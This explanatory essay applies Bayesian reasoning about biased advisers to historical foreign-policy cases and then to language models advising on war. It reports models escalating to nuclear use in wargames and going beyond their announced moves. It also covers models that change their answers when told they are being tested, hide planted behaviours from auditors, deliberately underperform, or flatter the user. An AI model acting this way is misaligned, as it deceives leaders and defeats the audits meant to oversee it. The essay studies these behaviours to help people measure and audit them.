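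Suppose intelligence agencies produce a convincing file in 90% of cases where a country has banned weapons and, because they trust bad sources, in 40% of cases where it has none. If an official endorses only convincing files, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (0.90/0.40), however reluctant he was beforehand. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the country had the weapons should raise her estimate to 69%. If she assumes his endorsement is as strong as the fixed-tilt hawk's "no", which has a ratio of 8, she will raise it to 89%.

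Powell's endorsement had other weaknesses as evidence. When George W. Bush asked for it in January, Powell may have thought that refusing would end his influence without preventing the war. Elizabeth Saunders said at the event recorded in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that hawkish presidents can win doves over with fairly minor procedural concessions, such as seeking authorization from Congress or the United Nations. Bush had gone to the United Nations in September 2002, as Powell had urged, and that concession may have contributed to Powell's later support.

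Saunders thinks a dovish president who wants to stay out of a war has a harder task. The president would benefit if a well-known hawk such as John Bolton said publicly that the war was a bad idea, but would have to offer Bolton a great deal to say it.

Brent Scowcroft's unsolicited advice to President George W. Bush in August 2002 was close to advice against type. Scowcroft was a Republican and a friend of Bush's father, and had helped run the 1991 war against Iraq as the father's national security adviser. In a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Don't Attack Saddam", he argued that an invasion would damage the campaign against terrorism. Bush invaded Iraq seven months later.

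At least two things could explain why the warning failed. If Bush was already nearly certain that war was right, even a hawk's "no" should not have stopped him, as with the leader at 95% in the fixed-tilt example. He may also have found Scowcroft's advice unsurprising. Scowcroft had long defended the decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, so anyone who knew his views on Iraq could have predicted that he would oppose doing it in 2003. Bush may have seen him as a cautious man repeating himself, even though newspaper readers saw a Republican veteran of the Gulf War breaking with a Republican president.

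### Reagan with Gorbachev, Begin with Sadat

Goldfien (2025) points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that research on hawks and peace has concentrated on leaders who answer to voters, although most international rivalries include at least one leader who does not. He argues that a hawk's advantage in making peace depends on *electoral accountability*, meaning voters' power to reward or punish a leader in elections.

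To end a rivalry, a leader has to be willing to make peace and able to carry it through at home. Doves are more willing, but voters trust hawks more when they seek peace. That trust can decide whether an agreement survives in a democracy, but it matters much less in an autocracy, so a dove there can act on his preferences.

| | Advantage in making peace: democracy | Advantage in making peace: autocracy |
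|---|---|---|
| Hawk | High | Low |
| Dove | Low | High |

Some autocrats answer to other powerful people in the regime, but Goldfien argues that these people usually know a good deal about foreign affairs. A hawk's support for peace is persuasive because he knows things his audience doesn't, so it should do little to persuade an audience that is already well informed.

Goldfien classified each leader by the views he held before taking office and early in his tenure, to avoid inferring his leaning from the peace he made. Ronald Reagan counts as a hawk because he had spent years attacking détente, the earlier easing of tension with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev counts as a dove because he considered the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan a mistake and was calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons before he came to power.

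Americans' approval of Jimmy Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while their approval of Ronald Reagan's rose sharply when he began to negotiate. Mikhail Gorbachev did not have to worry much about polls. He removed the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, appointed officials who favoured cooperation, and pressed for arms control. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987.

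Goldfien also finds evidence of how each leader judged the other. Gorbachev wrote after Reagan's death that his most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Richard Nixon had made a similar argument to Gorbachev in July 1986, urging him not to wait for a more dovish president, though Gorbachev apparently needed little persuading. Reagan concluded at their first meeting that Gorbachev was less rigid than earlier Soviet leaders. He wrote in his diary that he had refused when some of his officials wanted to dismiss a Soviet proposal for nuclear reductions as a publicity stunt.

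These findings help explain the Arctic experiments, in which Americans trusted a foreign dove's offer more than a hawk's. A foreign leader may find a hawk less sincere but still a better partner, because a hawk can get an agreement accepted at home. Survey respondents may not consider this, but a leader deciding whether to negotiate has to.

A study by Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, cited by Goldfien, found that Israelis generally thought Menachem Begin's concessions to Egypt were reasonable because they believed a man with his views would have made them only if there was no other choice. Just before Israel's parliament voted on the Camp David accords in 1978, 75% of Israelis supported the deal. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, had offered terms to American diplomats within months of taking power, and in November 1977 he flew to Jerusalem to address the Israeli parliament. Several of his foreign ministers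 and senior aides resigned during the peace process, but he continued with it. According to Henry Kissinger, Sadat believed that a strong Israeli leader, rather than an affable one, would make peace.

It is harder to show that the leaders' leanings caused these results. The comparison between Carter and Reagan is weak because Carter faced a Soviet government that invaded Afghanistan, while Reagan faced one that later withdrew. Americans could see that Gorbachev was different, and 60% of them said so in 1987, so they might also have supported a dovish president who negotiated with him. Israelis had likewise watched Sadat come to Jerusalem. The selection problem applies here too, since Reagan and Begin made their agreements when the other side had given everyone good reason to want one.

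Both of Goldfien's main cases also pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both ended in peace, so they cannot show whether other pairings would have made peace. He chose two rivalries that differed in factors such as geography and the balance of power, to make it less likely that one of these explained both outcomes. He also mentions that Israel made peace with Jordan's dovish King Hussein in the 1990s but not with Syria's hawkish Hafez al-Assad. That comparison varies the autocrat's leaning, though Israel's disputes with the two countries were different. Mao Zedong, who told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", is a harder case for the theory, because few people would call him a dove. Goldfien claims only that some pairings make peace more likely, and he suggests testing this on the full set of rivalries.

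Autocratic doves don't have to persuade voters, but they may still face more danger at home than his account implies, including from the army. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. Their opponents had other grievances besides foreign policy, and both agreements survived.

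## Tests of language models as advisers on force

A president learns an official's leaning over years of meetings, but she could learn something about a language model's leaning in a day by giving it thousands of invented crises and counting how often it recommends force. A *language model* is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes a reply to a text request called a *prompt*. The US Air Force already lets its personnel experiment with such systems through a service called NIPRGPT, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025).

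### What models recommend in a crisis

In an early test in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of the military or foreign policy of countries in a simulated world. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, and Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models in 2025. Developers have long since replaced the models in Rivera's test, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers have also begun to ask models for advice on fixed scenarios, which makes the models easier to compare.

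For their 2025 benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Jensen and colleagues had experts write 400 scenarios, then varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. In one scenario, a country rejects an old border treaty, thinks it can match its neighbour's forces, and must either accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. The models differed significantly on escalation but not on intervention, cooperation or alliances. Their recommendations also depended on the options offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but usually recommended a threat instead when that was an option.

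*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

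A single scale from dove to hawk does not describe all of these models well. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both "no escalation" (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

Models look far more warlike when they play the leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Over more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. Claude's record in the nuclear benchmark may contrast with this partly because different versions of Claude were tested, but the tasks also differed, since an adviser answering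 one question about one crisis does not face an opponent who escalates every turn.

The two benchmarks compare models only with one another, so they do not establish that a model is more hawkish than a human adviser would be. Lamparth and colleagues, whom Payne cites, compared models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. But that study dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

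### Why the rate of recommending force is not enough

A benchmark that measures only how often a model recommends force, however precisely, cannot give a leader the likelihood ratio of that recommendation. Suppose force is wise in half of all crises, and two models each recommend it 20% of the time, so they get the same score. The first recommends force in 35% of the wise cases and 5% of the unwise ones, so its recommendation has a ratio of 7. The second recommends force in 20% of both, so its ratio is 1 and its advice is no help in judging whether force is wise.

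Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were right. Neither benchmark has correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues point out that even experts can disagree sharply about such questions.

Researchers can check whether a model's advice depends on the facts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as either low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

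The average rating was about 21. The chance of success affected the rating most for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian deaths affected it most for the other three. Chupilkin's earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (2025), used seven variables and several kinds of intervention, including preemptive war and support for a partner country. Domestic support and a good chance of success could also outweigh the harms in that experiment.

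So these models' advice changes with the facts, unlike that of an adviser with a ratio of 1. However, the prompt stated whether success was likely. A leader usually wants an adviser who can work that out from incomplete and conflicting reports, and a model that responds sensibly to a stated probability could still be bad at estimating one.

### How stable the leanings are

An adviser's past record is useful to a leader only if the adviser will behave the same way when she consults him. Researchers have tested whether language models are consistent in this way by repeating a question and by changing its wording, the country or the language. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), for example, models decided whether to launch nuclear weapons after reading the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

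| What changed | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question five times) | Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | All five answers agreed on 43% of escalation questions |
| The country receiving advice | Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea |
| Added sentences about national survival and a nuclear strike | Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Nuclear threats or use changed by between −1 and +8 points, depending on the model |
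| One added sentence about being tested | Chupilkin | Willingness to start a war fell by 5 to 27 points, depending on the model |
| English to Japanese | *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Three Claude models launched 5 times in 180 runs instead of 52 |
| A deadline in the scenario | Payne | GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game instead of 17% of games |

Some of this variation may be reasonable. Countries have different nuclear policies, and a good adviser would take them into account. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and explain their answers, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A deadline can also change what is wise, but Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

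The language of the question is harder to defend as a reason for different advice. An allied government that consulted the same model in its own language could get different advice about the same crisis. Language also affected only some models. Gemini Flash 3 launched in 79% of English runs in which its side was dominant, and it was no more restrained in Japanese.

Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". *Alignment* here means whether an AI system acts in accordance with human goals and values. All 20 models became less willing to start a war, and the average rating fell from about 21 to 7. The models also gave different weight to the facts, so a leader could not correct for the added sentence just by adding 13 or 14 points back to every rating. Civilian deaths were now the most important factor for 12 models, up from three, mainly because the chance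 of success and domestic support counted for less. The weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase.

A change like this can make a likelihood ratio from earlier tests misleading. Suppose a model at first advises restraint as often as the fixed-tilt hawk does, in 40% of unwise cases and 5% of wise ones. If a phrase in the prompt raises both figures by 35 points, the likelihood ratio of its "no" falls from 8 to below 2. A leader who began 85% sure that war was wise should now be 75% sure after a "no", but if she relies on the old test results, she will put the chance at 41.5% and call off the war. In Chupilkin's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating fell from 27 to 0.06 when the prompt included the added sentence. The model then opposed practically every war it read about, so its opposition to a particular war gave almost no information about whether that war was wise.

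Random variation between answers is easier to deal with, because a leader's staff can ask the question many times. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same answer all five times on only 25% of escalation questions, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations (78%) came on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers, so someone who asked only once could easily have got the wrong idea of its advice. But twenty answers from one model are not equivalent to advice from twenty independent officials, because if the model's training makes it misjudge a certain kind of crisis, repeating the question will reproduce the mistake.

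Leanings also differ between versions of the same company's models. Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a 26% higher rate than the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured threats of force in the 2025 benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer conventional threats than any other model in the 2026 one, though the comparison is loose because the scenarios were different. A measured leaning applies to the version tested, not to the whole brand, and Chupilkin warns that companies can change the model behind a service without notice.

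### A test of honesty when interests differ

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would slant its advice to get something it wanted, which the crisis studies do not test. It used Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, as did the earlier example of a general and a president. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends one message about it to a listener, who wants to choose an action equal to the number. The prompt tells the model that its own payoff is highest if the action exceeds the number by a fixed amount, the *bias*.

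The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 and worded the instructions in three main ways. One version only stated the payoffs, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and the third said that honesty was important. They planned in advance to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. They collected 39,569 messages in all. They left Llama out of the averages because it broke the required format 16% of the time.

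In theory, a biased sender should report only which interval the number falls in, as the general did with "small" and "large", with fewer intervals as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.12, there should be two intervals, divided at 0.26. The table compares the most informative outcome possible in theory with what the models' messages conveyed, on a scale from 0 (the listener learns nothing) to 1 (she can recover the number fully).

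| Bias | Intervals in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the theory allows. Cai and Wang's human players had also told more of the truth than the theory predicted. The models conveyed almost the same amount of information whether the instructions stressed payoff or honesty.

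The messages were informative but not exactly honest, because the models usually reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, although a third of the prompts had stressed honesty. If the true number is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12, such a model reports 0.52, and a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

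A listener who does not know the bias will choose 0.52, which is what the model's payoff rewards. The result is harder to interpret than the title *Truthful AI Advisors* suggests, because the same messages could come from a simple habit of adding the bias or from a strategic adviser that expects the listener to believe the messages.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also checked whether the models could have played the theoretical strategy. When the prompt stated the right number of intervals, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models therefore had some ability to produce the strategy, though they may have remembered a standard textbook formula. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of messages.

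The first analysis of these messages was badly wrong. GPT-5.5 had named the exact seven intervals in most of its messages, but the program acting as the listener misread them and found only two. The researchers discovered the error by checking the text directly.

The paper acknowledges a more basic limitation, that the models had nothing to gain by being vague. The program that received their messages learned how each model's messages related to the true numbers, so it could undo a constant exaggeration. With such a listener, a model with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 on average if it reveals the number and about 0.050 if it uses the two intervals. The experiment therefore cannot show what the models would do if they could gain by hiding information.

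### Fixed tilt or strategy

The fixed-tilt model applies if a language model's leaning is a habit left by its training. If the system is instead pursuing an outcome, a leader should treat it as a strategic adviser. The crisis benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same recommendation to use force.

One way to distinguish a fixed habit of slanting from strategic slanting is to tell the model how the listener will react. In the cheap-talk game, the prompt could say that the listener always subtracts 0.12 from the report. If the number is 0.40, a model with a fixed habit would still report 0.52, while a strategic one would report 0.64 so that the listener ends up at 0.52. In a crisis scenario, the prompt could say either that the leader has already decided or that the adviser's recommendation will decide the matter. A model with a fixed habit would give the same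 advice in both cases, but a strategic one has more reason to slant its advice when it will be decisive.

Researchers could also vary the leader's own views and keep the facts the same. They would have to allow for flattery, because models adjust their answers to what the user believes, as shown in work by Sharma and colleagues that Chupilkin cites. A model that flatters would recommend force more often to a hawkish leader, while a model that favors force and argues strategically would make a stronger case to a dovish leader, who needs more persuading. If the model flatters, its advice is most informative when it contradicts the leader, whether the leader is hawkish or dovish.

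Payne's games show that models can behave strategically when the task calls for it. Each turn, the models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At the middle level, where nuclear moves began, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and sometimes explained that this was deliberate. But the game's design encouraged deception by separating the announcement from the action, and the prompts gave personalities to the leaders they played, one of them unpredictable. The results are therefore weak evidence that Claude would deceive a leader it was advising. They do suggest that the same model could have a fixed tilt in one role and act strategically in another, so a leader needs to know what instructions it has.

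### What an AI adviser has to lose

A human hawk who advises against a war may anger his allies, damage his career and give up a war he wanted. Some officials even resign in protest. A language model has no career or party, and it cannot resign. The company that made it has a reputation and customers to protect, which gives the company, but not the model, reasons to care about the advice.

A language model has no stake in the outcome, and how much this matters depends on what kind of adviser it is. Calvert's adviser has no stake either, but his "no" is still informative. A model with well-measured, stable error rates could be useful in the same way. If a model chooses its advice strategically, having nothing to lose removes one of the main reasons to believe it.

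A model also has no personal reason to advise against force just to look balanced, but training could have a similar effect. Developers train models partly on people's preferences among answers. If people tend to prefer cautious answers about war, a model may learn to advise restraint even when the case for force is strong.

A leader can find out what a model would have advised if the facts had been different, which would be hard with an official. With Kydd's mediator, the listener has to infer this from what she knows of his interests. If a model advises against an invasion, the leader's staff can raise the stated chance of success or lower the expected casualties and ask again. If it still advises against invading when the case for war is overwhelming, they should ignore its first answer. But the check works only if the model treats the altered cases like the real one, and Chupilkin's results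 show that a single sentence about testing can change how a model weighs the facts.

### Models as readers of biased advice

Leaders may also use models to summarize what human advisers have written. A summary that reads "both advisers oppose the war" is missing important information if it doesn't identify the advisers. In the earlier fixed-tilt examples, a leader who is 85% sure of war should drop to about 8% if two hawks independently advise restraint, but only to 69% if two doves do.

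Psychologists call a listener's alertness to unreliable speakers *vigilance*. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) distinguishes vigilance about a source's competence from vigilance about its motives. A model might discount a poorly informed general but still trust the word of a well-informed one who stands to gain from war.

People consider motives when they judge claims. According to research reviewed in *Under the Influence* (2026), they find scientific results less credible when they learn that the work was privately funded, and Bayesian reasoning describes their judgements well. But they are less alert to speakers who anticipate this reasoning and exploit it, such as a hawk who advises against force to seem fair-minded.

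These findings are about people. To allow for a source's motives, a model must identify what the source wants, and not all models do so reliably. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked the models they tested, outside the game, which action would be best for the listener and which for the sender. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 attempts and the other models in 39 of 60, with Llama accounting for most of the failures.

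A model can also understand a motive without allowing for it. In Payne's games, each model could see its rival's past announcements and actions, yet the others failed to adjust to Claude's habit of going further than it said. GPT-5.2 noticed the habit but attributed it to "poor self-calibration". In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did not do what it announced, then predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. The models had good reason to doubt an enemy's statements, so a slanted memorandum from the leader's own staff might be harder for them to catch.

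Chupilkin's experiment could be adapted to test this. His prompt attributes its forecasts to unnamed "analysts". A forecast of likely success should raise a model's willingness to fight less if the prompt describes the analysts as longtime supporters of military intervention than if it describes them as longtime opponents. A model that responded equally in both cases would be ignoring the source's leaning, and a leader who relied on its summaries would have to keep track of her advisers' leanings herself.

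## Reading an AI adviser whose leaning is hidden or adjustable

A leader who consults a language model may not know which way it leans. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to behave like the hawk in the fixed-tilt example, whose "no" had a likelihood ratio of 8, or like his mirror-image dove. (The figures for hawks and doves in this section are illustrative.) For her, the chance that the model advises against war is then 67.5% when war is unwise, the average of the hawk's 40% and the dove's 95%, and 32.5% when war is wise. Its "no" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1.

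If a leader began at 50%, the model's "no" lowers her probability that war is wise to 32.5%. It raises her probability that the model is a dove by more, from 50% to 77.5%, because a dove would say "no" in 77.5% of such cases and a hawk in only 22.5%. A leader who began 85% sure that war is wise would still be 73% sure after the "no" and should go ahead.

The leader can do better if her staff test the model first. If they give it five invented crises in which war is as likely to be wise as not, and it recommends war in four of them, the chance that it is a hawk rises to almost 98%. A recommendation against war in the real crisis would then lower her confidence that war is wise from 85% to 46%, which is low enough to stop her. The staff don't need to know the right answer to any of the five, only roughly how often war would be wise. But the test fails if the model's leaning appears only with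 certain countries or certain users.

### What audits can find

Researchers have tried to measure how often an audit uncovers a leaning that a model does not disclose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 audit targets from the model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained it not to disclose that behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally.

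The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the target. The best additional tool, which made the target continue many fragments of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58%.

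The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they used documents describing it, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs with the best tool. When they used example conversations and the stronger of two methods for suppressing confessions, the success rate averaged 22% across all tools. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped somewhat with the easiest targets but made the investigator slightly worse on those with the stronger suppression.

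These rates can be compared with what the leader at 85% needs. She should heed the supposed hawk's "no" only if the chance that it is really a dove is below about 4.5%. Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion that it is, and the audit finds nothing:

| Share of hidden doves the audit would catch | Remaining chance that the model is a dove |
|---|---|
| 22% | 16% |
| 58% | 9.5% |
| 81% | 4.5% |

An audit that matched the best result on the easiest targets would be just good enough, but one that matched the best tool's average result would not. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the staff can recognize the right guess among ten and that the audit raises no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when they altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often reported faults it did not have.

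Other exercises have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams of people to find an objective hidden in a model, three succeeded. In an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually in a model's ordinary training. A dovish leaning could develop in ordinary training without anyone planting it.

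### A dove mistaken for a hawk

A leader may also be confidently wrong about a model's leaning. If the leader who is initially 85% sure that war is wise mistakes a dove for the hawk, she will think that its "no" lowers the chance to 41.5%, when the chance is actually about 78%. If she always follows its advice, she will forgo 60% of the wise wars and decide correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 85% if she had consulted nobody.

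For a leader who favours war, mistaking a hawk for a dove does much less harm than mistaking a dove for a hawk. She ignores the hawk's "no" and is right 85% of the time, 1.75 percentage points less often than if she had judged the adviser correctly.

Several people could cause this mistake by changing a model's *setting*, meaning anything that alters how readily it recommends force. The developer can retrain the model or replace it with a new version. The leader's staff can rewrite the instructions that accompany every question. An intruder in the system might do either.

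Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how much a new version can change a model's threshold for recommending action. They asked 44 models whether it would be wise to use a particular tool in a simple physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, erred in opposite directions, one too reluctant to recommend acting and the other too ready.

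Dong and colleagues also changed thresholds deliberately through *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On a test of when to call a software tool, steering raised one Mistral model's rate of calling it from 37% to 55% but lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. Staff who checked only accuracy might not notice such a change. The researchers could also make a shift permanent by training a model to imitate its own steered copy.

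An adjustable leaning lets an opponent of the war fake advice that goes against the model's known leaning. If he knows that the leader thinks the model is hawkish, he can secretly switch it to a dovish setting, and the leader will mistake its "no" for a hawk's. A human hawk builds his reputation over decades, and nobody can replace his judgement overnight while leaving that reputation in place. If there is even a one-in-twenty chance that someone has switched the model, the leader who started at 85% in favour of fighting should still lean slightly towards it after a "no".

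She therefore needs to know who chose a setting, when, and whether anyone has changed it since the last test. The same applies to advice given as a number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models usually added the bias stated in their instructions to the true figure, so a listener who subtracts 0.12 to correct for that bias will end up 0.12 too low if somebody has reset it to zero.

She also needs to know how many times her staff asked. Suppose the hawkish model's answers vary at random, and an aide who wants peace asks up to five times and shows her the first "no" he gets. He will get one in 92% of cases where war is unwise but also in 23% of cases where it is wise, so the ratio between the two falls from 8 to about 4. She would then be 58% sure that war is wise instead of 41.5%, even though nobody changed the model's setting or altered its answer.

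### Asking one model at several settings

If the leader controls the setting, she can use it to find the model's estimate of how strong the case for war is. In the threshold example, the case could have any strength from 0 to 1, and the hawk with a threshold of 0.30 said "yes" to everything above that. Suppose the leader's staff can set a model's threshold to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. If the model recommends war at every setting up to 0.3 and restraint from 0.4 upwards, its estimate is between 0.3 and 0.4. That is below the leader's own threshold of 0.45, so she should hold back. The hawk would have said "yes" to the same case and misled her.

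This works perfectly only if the model reads the case correctly. For a model that makes mistakes, *signal detection theory*, which Dong and colleagues use, separates how well it tells the cases apart from how readily it says "yes":

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of cases where war is wise in which the adviser recommends it, F is the share of cases where war is unwise in which the adviser still recommends it, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The hawk, with H at 95% and F at 60%, has a sensitivity of 1.39 and a threshold of −0.95. The dove, with H at 40% and F at 5%, has the same sensitivity and a threshold of +0.95. They could be one model at two settings. A setting halfway between them would give the right advice about 76% of the time, whether war was wise or unwise.

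The table shows the advice the leader would get if she asked one such model at all three settings and its assessment of the evidence stayed the same.

| Hawkish setting | Middle setting | Dovish setting | Share of wise cases | Share of unwise cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | War | War | 40% | 5% | 8 for war |
| War | War | Restraint | 36% | 19% | 1.8 for war |
| War | Restraint | Restraint | 19% | 36% | 1.8 against war |
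| Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | 5% | 40% | 8 against war |

Three "no"s from one model have the same ratio as the hawkish setting's "no" alone, because once that setting advises restraint, the others are certain to agree. With two separate advisers, a hawk and a dove whose errors were independent, the leader could multiply their ratios, 8 and 1.58, to get 12.7. Doing this with two settings of one model would count the same reading twice. A leader who began 90% sure that war was wise would then lower that chance to 41.5% and call off the war, when the correct figure is 53%.

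The extra settings are still useful because they show how close the case was. Suppose a leader initially thought war was equally likely to be wise or unwise, and consulted only the hawkish and dovish settings. She would learn nothing when they disagreed, since they disagree in 55% of both wise and unwise cases. The middle setting shows which way the evidence leans. With it, she would be right 76% of the time, compared with 67.5% using only the hawkish or only the dovish setting.

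A leader's staff can check whether the settings that adjust an AI adviser's leaning work as intended. As they make the model more dovish, its advice on a given case should change at most once, from war to restraint. If it recommends restraint at the hawkish setting and war at the dovish one, the settings must be changing more than its threshold for recommending war, or its answers are varying at random.

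### Whether a new setting changes only the threshold

Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a threshold can move on its own. In four models from three developers, training on steered copies shifted the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. Training the models on correct answers instead raised their sensitivity and also moved their thresholds. However, the questions were about topics such as household tools. A government's staff would also usually change a model's leaning through written instructions, which the researchers did not test in this way.

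Two of their other findings make it harder to measure the strength of a case for war by adjusting a model's setting until its advice changes. The models responded to whether the evidence favoured acting, but hardly to how strongly it did. None was reliably more likely to approve a tool that helped a lot than one that helped a little. If a model treats a barely justified war and an overwhelmingly justified one alike, its advice will change at the same setting for both.

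The researchers also found that some apparent caution was only a preference for the word "No". They reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. For four of the 16 models tested this way, this preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance to act. A leader's staff could likewise ask a model both whether to attack and whether attacking would be a mistake. If it answers "No" to both, the answers contradict each other and don't help the staff decide whether to attack.

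Instructions can change both a model's threshold and how it responds to evidence. Chupilkin's added sentence about testing changed which facts most affected the models' answers. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to adopt a left-leaning persona endorsed messages less when the messages contained persuasion techniques. With a right-leaning persona, this difference almost disappeared. A change in threshold alone should have made the personas differ mainly in how much they endorsed overall.

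An instruction can also make a model less competent. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models that adopted the persona of a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on reasoning problems, on average, than those with an able-bodied persona. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but a similar loss in an adviser on war would be easy to miss. Suppose a hawkish instruction halves a model's sensitivity, but the model still says "no" in about a tenth of the leader's decisions. The ratio of its "no" falls from 8 to about 3, and after hearing a "no" she should remain 65% sure of war.

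Retraining carries a similar risk. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. After further training on 2,000 correct judgements of news texts, one model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it now tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Developers who retrained an adviser on border disputes, for example, could not assume that it had improved on naval blockades.

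Laubrock also told models how common AI-written texts were, which should have changed how readily they labeled a text AI-written. Models with only their initial training adjusted less than Bayes' rule requires, and most of the fully trained versions adjusted too much. So even if an instruction moves a model's threshold for giving an answer in the right direction, the staff have to measure how far it moved.

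### A model that agrees with the leader

Some models lean towards whatever the person asking already believes. Suppose a model reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, but when its reading contradicts the leader's stated view, it agrees with her anyway half the time. If she says she favours war, the model recommends it in 90% of cases where war is wise and 60% of cases where it is unwise, so this advice is only 1.5 times as likely when war is wise. The model advises against war in 40% of unwise cases and 10% of wise ones, so that advice is 4 times as likely when war is unwise. That ratio would be the same if the model never shifted its answers towards her view.

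If she had said she opposed war, the figures would be reversed, and the model's "yes" would be the answer worth attention. Disagreement can be even stronger evidence if the model defers to her view only when the evidence is weak. With a leader who favours war, it might then object to 40% of unwise wars and 5% of wise ones, as the hawk does. A confident leader would, in effect, have the like-minded adviser that is best for her according to Calvert's model, whichever way she leaned.

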